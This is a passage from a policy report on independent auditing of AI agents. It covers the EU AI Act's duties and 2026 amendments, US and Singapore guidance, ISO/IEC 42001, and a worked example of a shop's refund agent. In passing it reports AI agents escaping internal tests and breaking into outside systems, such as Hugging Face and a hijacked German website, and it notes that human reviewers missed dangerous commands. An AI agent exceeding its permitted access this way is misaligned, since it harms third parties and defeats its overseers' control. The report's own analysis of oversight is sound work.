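People who work with an agent every day know things that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. An employee who has handled complaints for three years may know that cracked kettles usually come from one courier, and would notice if the refund agent started receiving similar claims about another. Insiders can also act immediately. The employee who discovered the repeated photographs made refunds subject to approval within half an hour, while an annual auditor might have found the fraud months later.

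But speed helps only if someone decides to use it. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the attack but let the ExploitGym run continue. The same people may have to choose between stopping a project and meeting its deadline, and others may stop listening to a colleague who raises the alarm too often.

An outsider can improve a company's work even before reading any evidence. For example, Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because staff were collecting transcripts for METR. Outsiders can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of these companies could have assessed its competitors this way.

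Embedded evaluators are meant to provide both advantages. They see much of what employees see, and they don't have to wait for someone to select documents for them. But they may grow fond of the employees they work with. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally, but friendship is harder to prohibit. One remedy from financial auditing is rotation. In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's audit must give up that role after five years. A shorter period might suit AI because the field changes so fast.

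Giving an outsider access creates another way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had mistakenly exposed. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

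The shortage of auditors makes the rules on independence hard to follow. Brundage and colleagues observe that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it, and that excluding all of them could leave too few. They would ban direct shareholdings for the lead auditor and require others on the team to disclose theirs. Limits on income from one client cause a similar problem. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but a firm whose only clients were five AI developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each.

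The shop should find this easier. Its auditor needs to understand payments, access rights and testing, which many IT auditors already do, and can learn how agents differ from a specialist. If the shop can afford only five days of an outsider's time each year, it should use them on questions its own staff can't answer impartially, such as whether anyone read the alerts, whether approvers examined the changes before approving them, and how many customers complained before someone investigated.

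## What do laws and official standards require?

Few laws require a company to have its AI agents audited, so the shop would mostly be paying for those five days by choice. More laws require records, monitoring and human oversight. Authorities can enforce these laws, while official guidance describes what a government or regulator considers good practice. A voluntary standard such as AIUC-1 binds a company only if the company adopts it or agrees to it in a contract.

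### When an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law passed in 2024, has some of the most detailed rules. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission says in its FAQ that the Act's rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models both cover them.

Most of the duties that concern an auditor apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, an agent is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A listed agent is exempt if it does only narrow or preparatory work and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

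The classification therefore depends on what an agent is for, not on how much freedom it has. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can't send an email, while one that can empty its owner's bank account may not be. This is because the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not companies' profits.

### The duties, article by article

The Act calls the developer of a system its "provider". A company that buys a model, builds an agent around it, and runs that agent under its own name can be both developer and deployer.

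| Article | Who must act | Duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it automatically records events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | Developer | Design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign oversight to competent people with authority, and keep its own logs for at least six months |
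| 72 | Developer | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |
| 73 | Developer | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |

For most systems, Article 12 states what the logs are for but doesn't list the fields they must contain. It doesn't explicitly require a hash chain or a second record outside the agent's control, so a company could keep logs for six months and still be unable to show that they are complete. The six-month minimum is also too short for a company that is audited only once a year.

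The oversight rules are also general. Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and Article 26 requires overseers to have suitable training and support. Neither sets a minimum share of bad actions that overseers must catch. A company whose trained reviewers miss most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, could probably still argue that it had complied.

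Article 73 covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline for reporting is ten days for a death and two days for the most serious disruptions. The developer must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team that wants to repair an agent immediately should therefore get legal advice and save an exact copy first.

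Developers need written procedures for managing modifications. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the developer didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A developer can therefore avoid some new assessments by describing changes in advance, much as the shop and its auditor agreed on which edits would cancel the audit's conclusion.

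The developer usually carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. The 2026 amendments introduced a code under which assessors can register their competence in "Agentic AI", but a credit or recruitment agent still doesn't need an outside assessor.

### New dates after the 2026 amendments

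Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

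The postponement covers Articles 6 to 27, apart from one provision on guidelines. Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026, but they concern only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems don't apply yet, so developers have little to do under Articles 72 and 73 before December 2027. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

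The duties also will not apply to systems already in use by the new dates unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a bank introduces a credit agent in November 2027 and replaces its model three months later, the new model could well bring the agent under the rules, because the original Act treats a significant change as much the same as a substantial modification. This gives the bank a reason to keep an old model even when a newer one is safer.

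### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Since August 2025, separate duties have applied to developers of general-purpose models, the kind on which most agents run. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it gets this label.

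Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories monitor their models after release and keep safety records for at least ten years. They also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced versions, and promise not to retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith. These terms for evaluators come closer to independent examination than anything the Act requires for a credit agent.

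Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, therefore seems to be wrong when he tells MLex (2026) that the AI Office can't restrict models. He is more convincing when he says that a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model on the internet.

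In August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission's first regulatory move was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies. In October, the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside systems. It was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

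### Does the Act cover internal tests?

Those investigations may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic were running internal tests when their agents broke into real systems, and neither company had planned a real-world test of that kind. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to such cases.

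The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and said it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covers an agent that escapes from a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argues that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

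Uuk's position makes sense as policy, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not OpenAI called the run a test. It is less certain as a reading of the legal text, because an escape isn't a planned trial in real conditions, and reaching the internet doesn't by itself put a model on the market. The Commission may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model that powered a small share of the agents in the attack. If it was already on the EU market in July, an exemption for work before release would be hard to apply to those agents.

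Stanciuc reports another possible argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The timing is a further difficulty. The developers' duties had applied for almost a year when the attack took place in July, but the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August.

### US rules for agencies and banks

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) binds federal agencies but not private companies. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. After deployment, it must also monitor the system for harm and for changes, which would include a supplier's unannounced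 update. Someone in the agency who didn't develop the system must review it. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless they obtained a waiver.

NIST's work on agents is guidance. Besides its project on agent identity, NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions planned for single agents and groups of agents. Federal agencies already have to apply the general catalogue to their information systems, and companies can adopt it voluntarily. The catalogue covers event logging, least privilege, change control and continuous monitoring, and it requires independent assessors for all but the least sensitive systems. Under its change controls, the company running the refund agent would record and approve a new instruction before releasing it. The agent-specific versions should help with questions the general catalogue leaves open,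 such as whether an instruction counts as configuration.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other bank regulators on 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that had been the main US text on checking models at banks. It describes good practice for validating models before use, monitoring them afterwards and keeping an inventory of them. It also calls for "effective challenge", in which experts with enough independence and influence question a model and get it changed. Internal audit, where a bank uses it for this purpose, checks whether the whole process works.

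None of this formally applies to agents. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for these models under their general risk management. Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

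An opinion piece in American Banker complains that this leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI by themselves. The complaint is fair, but applying the old methods unchanged wouldn't have solved the problem. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which a bank can compare with real outcomes. An agent also takes actions, so the bank has to check its permissions and tool calls. The regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG (2026).

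### Singapore's framework and the Singapore Consensus

In January 2026, Singapore published guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and data before deployment, to decide which actions a person must approve, such as payments or irreversible deletions, and to check over time that this oversight still works. It also recommends testing agents, rolling them out gradually, monitoring them and informing users. These steps cover much of what an auditor would ask for, but the framework doesn't require companies to hire one.

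The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a separate international document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets priorities for safety research and has no legal force. A companion report on agents lists auditability as the third of ten principles. The report places it under design and development, alongside least privilege and traceable identity, and places monitoring and human oversight under operation. This order makes sense because a team can add a monitor to a running agent but can't recover an approval that nobody recorded. The report also warns that the evidence behind its principles varies considerably and that groups of agents are among the least settled areas.

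### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certified company must assess risks and impacts, control planned changes, monitor its systems, carry out internal audits and correct problems. The standard's list of possible controls includes event logs, but a company can leave out a control if it justifies the decision.

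An outside certification body examines documents, interviews staff and samples records. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. The auditor might ask how the shop approves changes to its refund agent, then trace a few changes through the process. But the standard sets no maximum failure rate, and the auditor doesn't have to test whether the agent pays out when it reads a forged approval. The shop could pass with an agent that fails 7.5% of such tests, provided the shop had assessed the risk, recorded its decision to accept that risk and followed its own procedures.

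Software buyers know this limit from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which certifies how a company works, not each program it sells. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is useful evidence that someone is responsible for the agent and that the company keeps records. Buyers should check the certificate's scope, since it may cover only one department or product. The certificate doesn't replace the AI Act's conformity assessment.

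The table compares the main texts. For the bank guidance, the entries describe the models it covers.

| Text and status | Logs | Monitoring | Human oversight | Change control | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (binding, mostly from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for some systems |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (binding) | Records of tests and incidents | Yes, of risks and incidents | Not specified | Updated documentation | The Commission may evaluate a model |
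| M-25-21 (binding on US agencies) | No general rule | Yes | Yes | Monitoring must detect changes | A reviewer inside the agency |
| NIST's control catalogue (binding on US agencies, voluntary for companies) | Yes | Yes | No general rule | Yes | Yes, for most systems |
| US bank guidance (not enforceable, excludes agents) | Documentation | Yes | Challenge by experts | Yes | Internal audit, where used |
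| Singapore's framework (guidance) | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Gradual rollout | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Yes, unless justified | Yes | Depends on the company's risks | Yes | Yes, of the management system |

### The refund agent in a shop and in a bank

Suppose the online shop is in the EU. Refunding kettles isn't an Annex III purpose, so the agent isn't high-risk, and the Act's rules on logs, monitoring and serious incidents won't apply to it even after December 2027. Since August 2026, customers must be told that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* describes this requirement as one of the Act's main effects.

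Older laws also apply to the shop. If the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, data-protection law normally requires the shop to notify the authority within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless harm is unlikely. The shop needs logs to work out whose address the agent sent and whether this has happened before. Accounting law requires the shop to keep payment records for years, but those show only that the money moved, not why the agent sent it.

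Suppose an EU bank uses the same agent to refund card fees of up to 200 euros. That use isn't high-risk under the AI Act either. If the bank also lets the agent decide which customers can have a 500-euro overdraft, the agent is assessing credit. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose rules now start in December 2027. From then on, the bank would need logs, trained overseers and an assessment of the agent's effect on customers' rights. Using AI to detect fraud doesn't count as credit assessment.

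If the bank bought the agent only for customer service and then gave it a high-risk purpose, such as handling overdrafts, the bank would take over the developer's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original developer must then supply documentation, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. The bank should check the contract for such an exclusion before it adds overdrafts to the agent's tasks.

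The bank already has stricter duties that apply whether or not it uses AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to record, test and approve changes to their computer systems and to report major incidents. Auditors, who can be bank employees if they are appropriately independent, must regularly examine how the bank manages its technology risks. The refund agent is part of the bank's computer systems, so it already falls within these audits, even when it handles only card fees.

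Under the 2026 guidance, a US bank has to consider the agent's parts separately. If the agent uses a traditional statistical model to score each claim for fraud, the guidance covers that model but not the agent that reads the score and decides what to do. A validator who tested only the model could find its scores accurate and miss that the agent ignores them when a customer pleads. The bank would do better to test the two together, which the guidance allows but doesn't require or recommend.

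### Records that nobody independent has to read

These rules require extensive record-keeping but little independent review of the records. At 70 refunds a day, the shop would collect traces of about 12,800 refunds in six months. Even if its agent were high-risk, everyone reading those traces could work for the shop or its supplier. A national authority could demand the logs only if it had a reason to.

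The same problem exists at the largest developers. Brando Benifei, a leading member of the European Parliament on AI, said of OpenAI's escaped agent that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Next Web, which quotes him, also reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Incident reporting has since become more formal, though the company under investigation still writes the report. According to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, OpenAI sent the Commission a report in September about a website its agents had taken over.

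The 2026 amendments give the AI Office stronger powers to investigate agents whose developer also made the underlying model. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, appoint independent auditors and order a company to preserve data. The amendments don't require every such agent to be audited. Companies that build their own agents around a bought model fall under a national authority instead.

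Customers can't fill this gap. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer's claim, the customer sees only one email and can't know whether the agent refused 200 similar claims that month. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's actions to a person who authorised them and contest those actions afterwards, but find few documented systems that reliably allow both.

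A modest rule could require an outsider to examine a random sample. The outsider could draw 300 of a year's refund decisions from the payment system and the complaints file and compare them with the traces, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. If all 300 were correct, the shop could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of its decisions were wrong. Such a small sample would probably miss rare frauds and leaked addresses, so the outsider would also need to see the alerts and what the staff did about them.
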